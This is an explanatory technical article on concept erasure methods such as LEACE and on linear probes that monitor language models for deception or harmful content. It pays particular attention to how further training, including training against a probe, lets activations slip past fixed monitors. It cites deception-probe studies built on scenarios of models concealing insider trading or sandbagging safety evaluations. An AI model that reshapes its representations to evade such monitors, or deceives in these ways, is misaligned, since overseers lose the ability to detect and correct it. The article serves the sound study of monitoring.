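# Concept erasure and probe-based monitoring when the model adapts

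## Erasing a concept, reading a concept, and what adaptation means

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers called an activation. This vector often contains traces of properties that people can name, such as the harmfulness of a request, the truth of a sentence, or the gender of the person a text describes. Concept erasure methods edit activations so that a chosen property no longer shows in them. Probe-based monitoring fits a small classifier, called a probe, to the activations and flags when the property appears. Researchers have mostly tested both on models whose weights stay fixed. In practice, developers keep training their models, and in some recent experiments the training rewards a model for representing a concept where the probe no longer detects it.

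### Activations, probes and directions

Transformer language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). This vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its result back, where it stays unless a later layer removes it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, the vector has 4,096 entries. Below, "activation" means such a vector at a given layer, for one token or averaged over several, and "concept" means a labelled property of the input or output.

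A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation $x$ by a fixed weight, then sums the products and an offset to get the score $w \cdot x + b$. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study the inside of a network, and observed that classes became easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. Fitting a probe takes a few hundred labelled examples and ordinary logistic regression.

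Suppose activations had only two entries. Harmful requests form a round cloud centred on (3, 1), and harmless ones form a round cloud centred on (1, 1). The difference of means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, is (2, 0), an arrow pointing right. A probe with weights (1, 0) and offset −2 gives mostly positive scores to harmful requests and mostly negative scores to harmless ones. The score depends only on position along the probe's weights, so moving both clouds up or down doesn't change any scores.

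The difference of means can also serve as a probe, but it is not always the best detector. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) illustrates why with a similar drawing. Suppose the length of a request also pushes activations along the diagonal (1, 1), whatever the request is about. The clouds stretch into slanted ellipses that overlap when projected onto the horizontal axis. Their centres have not moved, so the difference of means is still (2, 0). But the weights (1, −1) cancel the effect of length exactly and keep the clouds apart, so logistic regression will shift its weights towards these. The direction along which the concept shifts the activations and the direction that best detects it now differ by 45 degrees, so one can rotate without ruining the other.

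A model's behaviour does not determine either direction. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A probe trained before the rotation would then generally point the wrong way. This case is extreme, but it shows why unchanged outputs are no evidence that a probe still works.

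Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. An alarm needs a threshold, which AUROC doesn't take into account, so a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positives when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using AI agents, a probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the threshold was set to allow 2% false alarms on neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to allow 1%.

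### Two promises

Erasing a concept usually means removing it from a model's activations. People want this for fairness (a classifier should not use gender) and for research (to see what the model does without the concept). *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves a narrower guarantee for its method, least-squares concept erasure, which stops every linear classifier from detecting the concept while changing the activations as little as possible.

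Belrose and colleagues argue that if no classifier in some family can predict a concept better than a constant guess, the model cannot use the concept either, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear classifiers may not meet this condition, because the layers above the edit are not linear. Their reply is that interpretability research has found networks encoding features in linear subspaces, which suggests that linear methods may be enough. This reply rests on an empirical assumption about how networks store features, which further training can change.

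A monitoring probe is meant to detect a concept when it is present. Its main advantage is that it is cheap, because the model computes its activations anyway and the only added cost is running the probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) put the saving over a language-model monitor at more than 10,000-fold. Google has deployed such probes against cyber-misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. However, probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones, even though the model itself had not changed.

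Erasure, in the everyday sense of the word, fails if any reader can recover the concept. Monitoring works as long as the reader that is running can detect it. Both therefore fail when the concept survives in a form that nobody is checking for. If a new probe can recover the concept, erasure has failed, but monitoring could probably be restored by running that probe.

### A probe on a model that has not adapted

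*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) provides a well-known benchmark for monitoring. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B for the study. Its main probe was a logistic regression trained on simple contrasting material, in which the model was instructed either to be honest or to deceive. The team then applied the probe to more realistic scenarios, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe flagged 95 to 99% of deceptive responses.

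Apollo Research judged the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception. The probe fired on honest confessions of earlier deception. It also scored honest answers in scenarios about deception much higher than ordinary chat, which led the team to suspect that it partly detects text related to deception, whether or not anyone is deceiving. If so, a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary chat understates the rate in the conversations where a monitor matters. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found the same weakness in later deception probes and concluded that developers should match probes to particular kinds of deception instead of looking for a universal probe.

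The published catch rate needs a correction. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and could reproduce the published figure only by copying a discrepancy between the released code and the described method. The described method averages the scores within each answer and sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary answers exceed it. The code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the answers. With the threshold set as described, the catch rate fell from 96% to 73.2% on one of the test sets, in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. The lower catch rate implies a stricter threshold, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. The AUROC figures do not depend on a threshold, so the correction does not change them.

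Cooney and colleagues also tested the method on a new, more varied set of prompted lies, where it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the catch rate and the share of honest answers correctly passed) of 0.84 on Llama-3.3-70B. On models fine-tuned to hide something, its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to guessing, even though the team fitted a fresh probe to each model. The unfamiliar kind of lie explains at least part of this drop, because for one of the hidden behaviours, concealing a belief about the user's gender, the probe did almost as badly when a prompt alone produced the behaviour. The fair baseline for an unadapted model is therefore a probe that ranks answers very well when the lies resemble its training material, but whose catch rate depends heavily on the threshold.

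### Three kinds of adaptation

Adaptation here means that training has changed the weights, and therefore the activations. It does not imply that the model planned the change. For this reason, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, prefer "circumvention" to the common term "obfuscation". The gradient routes information around a constraint wherever that lowers the loss.

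Ordinary further training, such as turning a base model into a chat model, doesn't involve the probe and puts no particular pressure on the concept, but it still shifts the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four base models with their successors. The difference between mean activations on unsafe and safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes' AUROC on the main test set had changed by no more than 0.027.

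Training a model while an erasure is in force is different because the edit blocks the concept at some layer while the weights around it keep changing. If the concept helps with the task, the task loss falls whenever the information gets past the edit in another form, so gradient descent favours changes that let it through. This happens even though the training doesn't reward the model for hiding anything, and the pressure lasts as long as the model would do better with the concept than without it.

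Training a model on the probe's own score puts the most direct pressure on the probe. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used probes for harmfulness and dishonesty as the only alignment signal, and compared frozen probes with probes refitted as the model changed. The score can fall because the model has stopped producing harmful answers, or because the activations have moved across the probe's boundary while the answers stay as harmful as before. Because the score falls in both cases, any such experiment has to measure behaviour separately.

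People can also try to evade a monitor by crafting inputs, but this leaves the model's weights unchanged and is a separate subject.

### What "still monitorable" can mean

Fel and colleagues argue that we can say whether a concept is still monitorable after any of these changes only as precisely as we specify the detector. They order the possible detectors by how much of the original probe has to be replaced.

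| Level | Detector | What stays the same from the original probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reused linear probe | Direction, type of probe, layer, model |
| 2 | Refitted linear probe | Type of probe, layer, model |
| 3 | Refitted nonlinear probe | Layer, model |
| 4 | Probe at another layer | Model |
| 5 | Separate model that evaluates the input or output | Nothing |

In the two-dimensional picture, a lower level can fail while the next one holds. Suppose training moves the harmful cloud from (3, 1) to (1, 3) and leaves the harmless one at (1, 1). The old probe, with weights (1, 0) and offset −2, now gives both clouds an average score of −1, so level 1 has failed. Level 2 still holds, because a new probe with weights (0, 1) separates the clouds as well as the old one did before training. Now suppose instead that both clouds end up centred on (1, 1), with the harmful one stretched along the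 rising diagonal and the harmless one along the falling diagonal. No weighted sum of the entries will separate them, so level 2 has failed. Level 3 still holds, because subtracting 1 from each entry and multiplying the two results gives a product that is mostly positive for harmful requests and mostly negative for harmless ones.

Something close to this second case occurred in a real network. Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2, an image model, to tell land birds from water birds in photographs where the background always matched the bird. They kept LEACE applied at the ninth layer to erase the background. At that layer, the original direction detected the background with an AUROC of 0.44, a refitted linear probe reached 0.59, and a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, both linear detectors could detect the background again. At the ninth layer, then, the background was gone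 at level 1 (the original direction), nearly gone at level 2 (a refitted linear probe), and almost perfectly readable at level 3 (a nonlinear probe).

(The 0.59 does not by itself contradict LEACE's guarantee. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of erasure in shared embeddings, explains that equal group means do not make every linear score uninformative under AUROC. The guarantee concerns expected loss, and AUROC measures ranking.)

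Claims of survival are therefore easy to misread when they don't specify a level. Libon and colleagues write that their method does not lose oversight. Their evidence is that a probe newly trained on the finished model does about as well as one trained on the base model, which supports a claim about level 2. A company that already runs a probe and does not plan to refit it needs level 1, and success at level 2 is not evidence of that. At level 5, a separate model may well detect harmful text, but this does not establish that the concept is readable inside the trained model.

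Levels 2 to 4 also require labelled examples to fit a new probe, a requirement that tends to be hidden in experiments. Labelled examples of harmful requests are easy to get because people can label the text, but labelling lies requires knowing what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models that others had trained to deceive or conceal, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. An experimenter who built the deception into a model can refit a probe in minutes. Someone monitoring for deception that nobody planted may have no labels to refit it with, and so may be limited to level 1.

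## What linear erasure proves

Erasure theory mostly concerns refitted linear probes. *LEACE* proves when no such probe can find a concept in a set of activations, and a single matrix is enough to enforce that condition. Later training can make each of the proof's assumptions false.

### Guardedness

$X$ is the activation on a randomly drawn input, and $Z$ is the input's label, say 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. A predictor turns $X$ into a guess, and a loss function scores the guess against the label, with lower scores better. A predictor can also ignore the activation and make the same guess every time. If 30% of requests are harmful, the best constant guess is a probability of 0.3, and its average cross-entropy (the usual loss for training classifiers) is 0.61. Belrose and colleagues call the best loss of a constant guess the trivially attainable loss.

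Guardedness is defined relative to a family of predictors, which includes all constant guesses, and a family of losses. $X$ guards $Z$ if, for every loss in the family, the best predictor does as badly on $X$ as it could on any activations. Since constant guesses are always available, this means that no predictor in the family achieves a lower loss than the best constant guess.

In linear guardedness, the predictors are all functions $b + w \cdot x$, and the losses are all non-negative functions that are convex in the prediction. For a convex loss, the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex, but the error rate, which counts wrong classifications, is not.

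Because the definition leaves out the error rate, a dataset can satisfy it even when a linear classifier is more accurate than guessing the most common class. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) had used a definition of linear guardedness that rules out such datasets. Suppose each activation is a single number, and harmful and harmless requests are equally common. Harmful requests sit at 1 three times out of four and at −3 otherwise, while harmless ones sit at −1 three times out of four and at 3 otherwise. Both groups average zero. A threshold at zero classifies 75% of requests correctly, and the AUROC is 0.56. Yet no linear predictor achieves a lower cross-entropy or squared error than a constant, because the misclassified requests lie three times as far from zero and cancel the gain on the rest. The refitted probe's AUROC of 0.59 on DINOv2 may have arisen in the same way.

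*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses a version of guardedness that tolerates a small leak. It requires that the best predictor in the family lower the cross-entropy by less than some $\varepsilon$ compared with a constant guess. For cross-entropy, Belrose and colleagues' definition amounts to meeting this requirement for every positive $\varepsilon$.

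### Why equal averages are enough

Checking every linear predictor under every convex loss sounds hopeless. Belrose and colleagues prove that it comes down to comparing averages, because these conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss.
- The average activation is the same in every class.
- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label.
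- Every linear predictor has the same average output in every class, a property that fairness researchers call statistical parity.

To see why equal averages rule out every linear predictor, take any predictor $b + w \cdot x$ and any convex loss $L$.

1. Look at the harmful requests alone. They all have the same label, so the loss on each depends only on the prediction.
2. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The average loss on harmful requests is therefore at least the loss at their average prediction.
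3. The predictor is linear, so the average prediction equals the prediction at the average activation.
4. The same holds for harmless requests. If both groups have the same average activation $\mu$, the bound for each group uses the same prediction, $b + w \cdot \mu$, which is a constant guess.

In symbols, with $E$ for the average,

$$E[L(b + w \cdot X, Z)] \;\ge\; E[L(b + w \cdot E[X \mid Z],\, Z)] \;=\; E[L(b + w \cdot \mu,\, Z)].$$

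The predictor thus does no better than one particular constant guess, and so no better than the best one.

The converse needs only cross-entropy. Suppose the averages differ, and start from the best constant guess, with all weights at zero. If $p$ is the share of harmful requests and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the two average activations, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$-\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = -p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

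A linear probe can beat a constant guess only if the class means differ. If they do, small weights along the difference of means lower the loss, although that direction may be a mediocre detector.

### Deriving the smallest edit

An affine eraser replaces each activation $x$ with $Px + b$, where the matrix $P$ and the vector $b$ are fixed. Let $c$ be the vector of covariances between the activation's entries and the label. After the edit, the covariances are $Pc$, because adding a constant doesn't affect covariance. The edited activations are therefore linearly guarded exactly when $Pc = 0$. With more than two classes, $c$ becomes a matrix with one column per class, and the condition is still $Pc = 0$.

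Many matrices satisfy it, including the zero matrix, which also erases all other information. LEACE uses the one with the smallest mean squared change, computed in three steps.

The whitening step subtracts the average activation $\mu$ and multiplies by $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activation's entries. The resulting coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance one. Their covariance with the label is $Wc$, where $c$ is the original activation's covariance with the label. If we rotate the axes so that one points along $Wc$, only the coordinate on that axis covaries with the label.

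The projection then sets the label's coordinate to zero. Each entry of the original and edited activations is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates. An edited entry has zero covariance with the label only if its weight on the label's coordinate is zero. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the mean squared change in an entry is the sum of the squared changes in its weights. The edit with the smallest mean squared change therefore sets that one weight to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

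Unwhitening multiplies by $W^{-1}$ and adds $\mu$ back. With $\Pi$ for the orthogonal projection onto $Wc$, the whole edit is

$$r(x) = x - W^{-1}\,\Pi\, W (x - \mu).$$

For a concept with two values, this multiplies out to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\; c.$$

LEACE subtracts a multiple of $c$ from each activation. The multiple is proportional to the activation's centred score under ordinary least-squares regression, whose weights are $\Sigma^{-1}c$. For two classes, $c$ is parallel to the difference of means, so LEACE uses both of the directions that Marks and Tegmark distinguished. It measures the concept with a direction suited to detecting it, then removes it along the direction in which the concept shifts the activations.

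When these directions differ, the projection is oblique, meaning that the edit moves each activation along $c$ onto a surface that is not perpendicular to $c$. The condition $Pc = 0$ fixes only the direction of movement, so the surface can be chosen freely, and a tilted one can lie closer to the data on average. Earlier researchers had assumed that an eraser should project orthogonally, because that gives the nearest point on a given surface. Belrose and colleagues also prove that the same $P$ stays optimal if the squared change weights some entries, or combinations of entries, more than others.

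Here is a case small enough to work by hand. Two equally common classes, with labels +1 and −1, have average activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The total covariance of the activations is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and their covariance with the label is $c = (1, 0)$. The regression weights are $\Sigma^{-1}c = (2/3, -1/3)$, and the fraction in the formula comes to $x_1 - x_2/2$. Subtracting this from the first entry gives

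$$(x_1, x_2) \;\mapsto\; (x_2/2,\; x_2).$$

LEACE's mean squared change is $E[(x_1 - x_2/2)^2] = 2 - 1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. The orthogonal projection maps the activation to $(0, x_2)$, with a mean squared change of $E[x_1^2] = 2$. LEACE changes the activation less because it keeps $x_2/2$, the best linear prediction of $x_1$ from $x_2$, in the first entry. It can keep this part because $x_2$ has the same mean in both classes.

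For example, whitening takes the activation (2, 1) to about (1.37, 0.37), the projection takes that to (0.18, 0.68), and unwhitening gives (0.5, 1), which matches the formula.

LEACE needs labels only to fit the eraser. Belrose and colleagues also describe a variant, Oracle LEACE, that uses the label of every activation at the time of the edit and so can make a smaller change. In the example, subtracting (1, 0) from one class and adding it to the other makes the class averages equal, with a mean squared change of 1.

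### How earlier erasers led here

*Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects the activations so that this classifier's score no longer varies, trains another classifier on the result, and repeats until new classifiers fail. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on GloVe, a collection of fixed word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-associated and the 7,500 most female-associated words. A linear classifier separated the two groups with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds.

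INLP needs many rounds because each one removes the direction a classifier uses to predict the concept, which usually isn't $c$. In the worked example, a least-squares classifier has weights parallel to (2, −1). Projecting out this direction moves the class averages to (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4), which are closer together but still different. The next round has to remove the only remaining direction, (1, 2), which leaves nothing of the activation. The mean squared change is then 4, the activation's entire variance.

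In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) treated erasure as a minimax game. One player picks an orthogonal projection to make prediction as hard as possible, and the other picks the best linear predictor on the projected activations. For linear regression, they solved the game exactly and found that the direction to remove is the covariance between activation and label. They also proved that INLP generally doesn't find this direction. For classification, they found no closed-form solution, so they optimised numerically with a method they named R-LACE.

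In practice, R-LACE needed far fewer directions than INLP. On short biographies encoded by BERT, an early language model from Google, a linear classifier could predict the person's gender with 99.3% accuracy. Removing one direction with R-LACE reduced this to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the majority gender. Removing one direction with INLP left it at 99.0%. INLP needed about 100 directions to get close to chance, and by then accuracy at predicting profession had fallen from 79.1% to 71.9%, compared with 78.9% after R-LACE.

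Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, used a simpler method, projecting out the difference between the class averages. One projection guarded gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The theorem in *LEACE* explains why this works, since the projection makes the averages equal. In the worked example, the projection is the map to $(0, x_2)$, which guards the concept but changes the activations more than necessary. LEACE also takes a single step and has a closed form, but it uses the oblique projection, which changes the activations less. Belrose and colleagues found it about 100 times faster than R-LACE on the BERT biographies.

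### Erasing at every layer

Later layers may rebuild a concept that was erased at only one layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to the input of every layer. It fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, runs the layer on the edited activations, and fits the next eraser to the output. The erasers are fitted in sequence because each edit changes the activations that later erasers receive, so averages fitted on the unedited model would no longer apply.

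INLP was too destructive for testing where BERT relies on part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on). Applied to single layers, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags predictable above chance, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The choice of eraser also changed the conclusion about where BERT relies on the tags, because INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE did the most at layer 11.

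For the main experiment, the team erased part-of-speech information from two families of language models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens, labeled by an automatic tagger, and evaluated them on about 4.2 million more. The table gives prediction loss in bits per byte of text for four of the seven models. SAL (spectral attribute removal) is an orthogonal eraser that also achieves linear guardedness. The control erases randomly chosen directions, equal in number to the rank of the covariance between the representations and the tags. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency, without context.

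| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random erasure had almost no effect, so the large losses under LEACE are good evidence that these models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. It is harder to say how heavily they rely on them. Belrose and colleagues attribute SAL's higher losses to collateral damage and note that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect. LEACE probably overestimates it too. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than the frequency baseline, even though a model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use token frequencies. Some of the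 loss presumably arises because the edits produce activations that the later layers never received in training. The weights also stayed fixed, so the models could not learn to compensate.

Oblique projections can also lengthen activations, and in early scrubbing runs some models' activations grew until the computation failed. The team fixed this by blending LEACE with the orthogonal eraser just enough to stop the total variance from growing. The blend keeps the guarantee because any weighted average of two matrices that send $c$ to zero also sends $c$ to zero.

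### The scope of the guarantee

The theorem covers only linear readers, at one layer, for one data distribution and one set of weights. Each limit comes from the proof or the derivation.

The proof uses averages over a particular population, which in practice are estimated from a sample. Guardedness on that sample may not extend to unseen data. A few hundred examples give slightly wrong averages for each of an activation's thousands of entries, so averages that match exactly on the sample will differ a little on new inputs.

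Linear erasure can also fail within subgroups, as Ravfogel and colleagues noticed when they introduced INLP. Suppose one entry of a representation is +1 for female nurses and male engineers and −1 for male nurses and female engineers, with equal numbers of each. Its average is the same for women and men, so a linear probe can't predict gender from that entry alone across the whole group, but it can do so perfectly among nurses.

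This limit may explain an awkward result in *LEACE*. The paper measured the gap between genders in how often a profession classifier recognised members of a profession, summarised over all professions. Erasing gender from the BERT biographies reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the erased activations raised it to 0.158. The theorem does not rule this out, because its guarantee covers the whole population, while the gap compares people within a profession.

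The condition $Pc = 0$ constrains activations only at the point of the edit, so the next layer can recompute the concept from the information that remains. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) observed this in AION-1, which they used to estimate galaxies' redshifts. They erased the galaxies' spatial extent from the output of the first of the model's twelve blocks, and it was decodable again one layer later. The model's weights were frozen, so a concept can return without any adaptation. Concept scrubbing addresses this by erasing the concept again at each layer.

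The vector $c$ is specific to the weights that produced the activations. Suppose training changes the covariance in the worked example from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.4). The old eraser still maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2/2, x_2)$, so the covariance after the edit is (0.2, 0.4), and a refitted linear probe can read the concept along the direction (1, 2). The eraser still removes the direction it was built to remove, but the concept now has a component outside that direction. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026), a study of neural encoders for transmitting data, describes the guarantee in this situation as "intact geometrically but vacuous operationally".

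**Linear readers.** Step 3 of the proof fails for a nonlinear predictor, whose average output need not equal its output at the average activation. Even a multiclass linear classifier can break the guarantee. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell considered four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with the concept alternating from one quadrant to the next. The whole dataset can be linearly guarded, but a four-class linear classifier can learn to predict the quadrant, which reveals the concept. The concept leaks because the classifier picks the highest of its four scores, which is a nonlinear operation. Earlier work had assumed that because a language model's final layer is linear, it could not recover an erased concept.

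Extending the guarantee to nonlinear classifiers has proved difficult. The method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) protected a concept against one chosen type of nonlinear classifier, but other types still recovered it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable edit can stop every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated.

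Different kinds of adaptation break different parts of this guarantee. Ordinary further training changes the weights. If it also changes the text the model writes, the activations on the model's own answers come from a new distribution too. A modest change can matter more for an eraser than for a probe. The old probes still worked after the rotations of 17 to 35 degrees that Tsatsos measured. But an orthogonal eraser fitted to the old direction would leave a fraction of the new difference of means equal to the sine of the angle, or between 29% and 57%, assuming the length of the difference had not changed.

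Training a model with a fixed eraser in place also breaks the guarantee by changing the weights, but in this case the task can reward the changes that break it. Refitting the eraser restores the guarantee for the current weights. If the eraser is refit often enough, the only way left around it is to encode the concept so that nonlinear readers can recover it but linear ones can't. Fel and colleagues found that training can produce such an encoding in a toy network.

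Training against a monitoring probe involves no eraser, so there is no erasure guarantee for it to break. But a fixed probe depends on the model's weights just as an eraser does, and the theorem shows how little has to change for the probe to fail. To remove the average gap in a fixed probe's score, training only has to make the difference between the class means perpendicular to the probe's weights. This is a single equation, while hiding the concept from every linear probe requires every entry of the difference to be zero, which means 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. Training against a repeatedly refitted probe pushes towards this much stronger condition. Until the class means match exactly, some linear probe on the trained model still beats a constant guess.

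## What can still be recovered from an unchanged model

Once the class means match, no linear probe beats a constant guess, but the activations can still determine the concept completely. For example, let $a$ and $b$ be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half. If the activation is $x = (a, ab)$ and the concept is $b$, then multiplying the two coordinates gives $a^2b = b$.

| $a$ | $b$ | Activation $(a, ab)$ |
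| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) |

Each class averages (0, 0), so the activations are linearly guarded. LEACE would return them unchanged because they have no covariance with the concept. Yet multiplying the two entries gives $a \cdot ab = a^2 b = b$.

A network can do this without a multiplication unit. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. If two such units receive $x_1 + x_2$ and $-(x_1 + x_2)$, their outputs sum to $|x_1 + x_2|$, which is 2 when $b = +1$ and 0 when $b = -1$. A linear probe applied after this small layer recovers the concept perfectly.

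Someone who already knows $a$ can recover $b$ without a nonlinear operation. The second entry equals $b$ in the activations with $a = +1$ and $-b$ in those with $a = -1$. As with gender among the nurses and engineers, a linear probe fitted to either group is always right on that group, while one fitted to both together learns nothing.

### Nonlinear readers

Real activations behave much like the example. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* compares linear and nonlinear probes on CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. The study applied LEACE to embeddings (the activations a model outputs for use in other tasks) from four image models with frozen weights. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe's AUROC was exactly 0.5 for every attribute. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model, because averages estimated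 from one sample don't exactly match those in another. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with at least one hidden layer, averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

The later layers of the edited model can also recover the erased quantity nonlinearly, as they did in the galaxy model. Zhang and colleagues found that after a single attention sub-layer, which mixes information between tokens, the quantity was almost as readable as it would have been without erasure. But some damage lasted to the end of the encoder, where a probe for redshift had recovered only about half of its loss.

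Both studies used frozen weights, so a gap like the one Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 can exist without any training around the eraser.

### Leakage among inputs that share a label

The main case in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* is a hospital that wants to share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can build detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital doesn't want to disclose which patients have a chest tube, because a tube reveals earlier treatment. The study used 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand and RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can predict whether a patient has a tube with an AUROC of 0.886 without looking at the embedding.

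After LEACE, the embeddings still contained information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides. A classifier given both the embedding and the diagnosis scored 0.771 when it compared patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis itself is no help. Two common checks did not detect this. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem guarantees. On new images, the best classifier given only the embedding scored 0.804, which is lower than the score from the diagnosis alone.

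The table gives AUROCs on new images. The study's own variant of LEACE, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), equalises the means within each diagnosis instead of over the whole population.

| What the reader predicts | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
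| The same, with logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Diagnosis, with a linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, with an MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Some of this leakage is unavoidable. A pneumothorax appears in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of images without a tube. If a linear score averages $g$ higher on images with a pneumothorax, and a tube makes no difference to the average score within each diagnosis, then the average scores with and without a tube differ by $(0.88 - 0.11)g = 0.77g$. Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so $g$ must be zero and the score is useless for the diagnosis. Therefore, if embeddings are linearly guarded against the tube but a linear probe can still detect the diagnosis, the tube must shift the probe's average score within at least one diagnosis.

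LEACE hurt the linear diagnosis probe so much for the same reason. To cancel the 0.77$g$, the edit has to lower the scores of patients with tubes, and treated pneumothoraces did become harder to detect than untreated ones. TC-LEACE avoids most of this damage because it preserves the association between diagnosis and tube. In the $(a, ab)$ example, with $a$ as the task label, it would delete the second entry and keep $a$.

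TC-LEACE's guarantee is also only linear, and the best reader did about as well against it as against LEACE. On new images, logistic regression did slightly better against TC-LEACE than against LEACE. The team attributes this to estimation error, since only about 100 images per training set showed a tube without a pneumothorax. When they fitted the erasers on the released embeddings themselves, which removes that error, logistic regression reached 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

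The X-ray evidence covers a single pair of labels, but the study also tested 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most of them only weakly associated. After LEACE, readers given the task label averaged 0.860 to 0.900, keeping 91.5% to 97.3% of the advantage over guessing that they had on unedited embeddings. Association between the labels can't explain most of this leakage, nor can it explain the leakage in the example, where $a$ and $b$ are independent.

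### What guardedness means for a downstream model

People often erase a concept so that a second model, trained on the edited activations, can't use it. This would work if the edit removed all mutual information (the number of bits one variable reveals about another) between the activations and the concept. By the data-processing inequality, no function of the activations reveals more about the concept than the activations do. Linear guardedness has no such guarantee for functions of the activations. In the example, the activations are useless to a linear probe, but the function $x_1 x_2$ reveals the concept.

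In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, under a restriction, the protection carries over when the second model is a linear classifier for a yes/no task. If linear classifiers gain less than $\varepsilon$ from the activations, they also gain less than $\varepsilon$ from the second model's yes/no answers. This holds because thresholding a linear score and then guessing the concept from the answer amounts to a single thresholded linear score.

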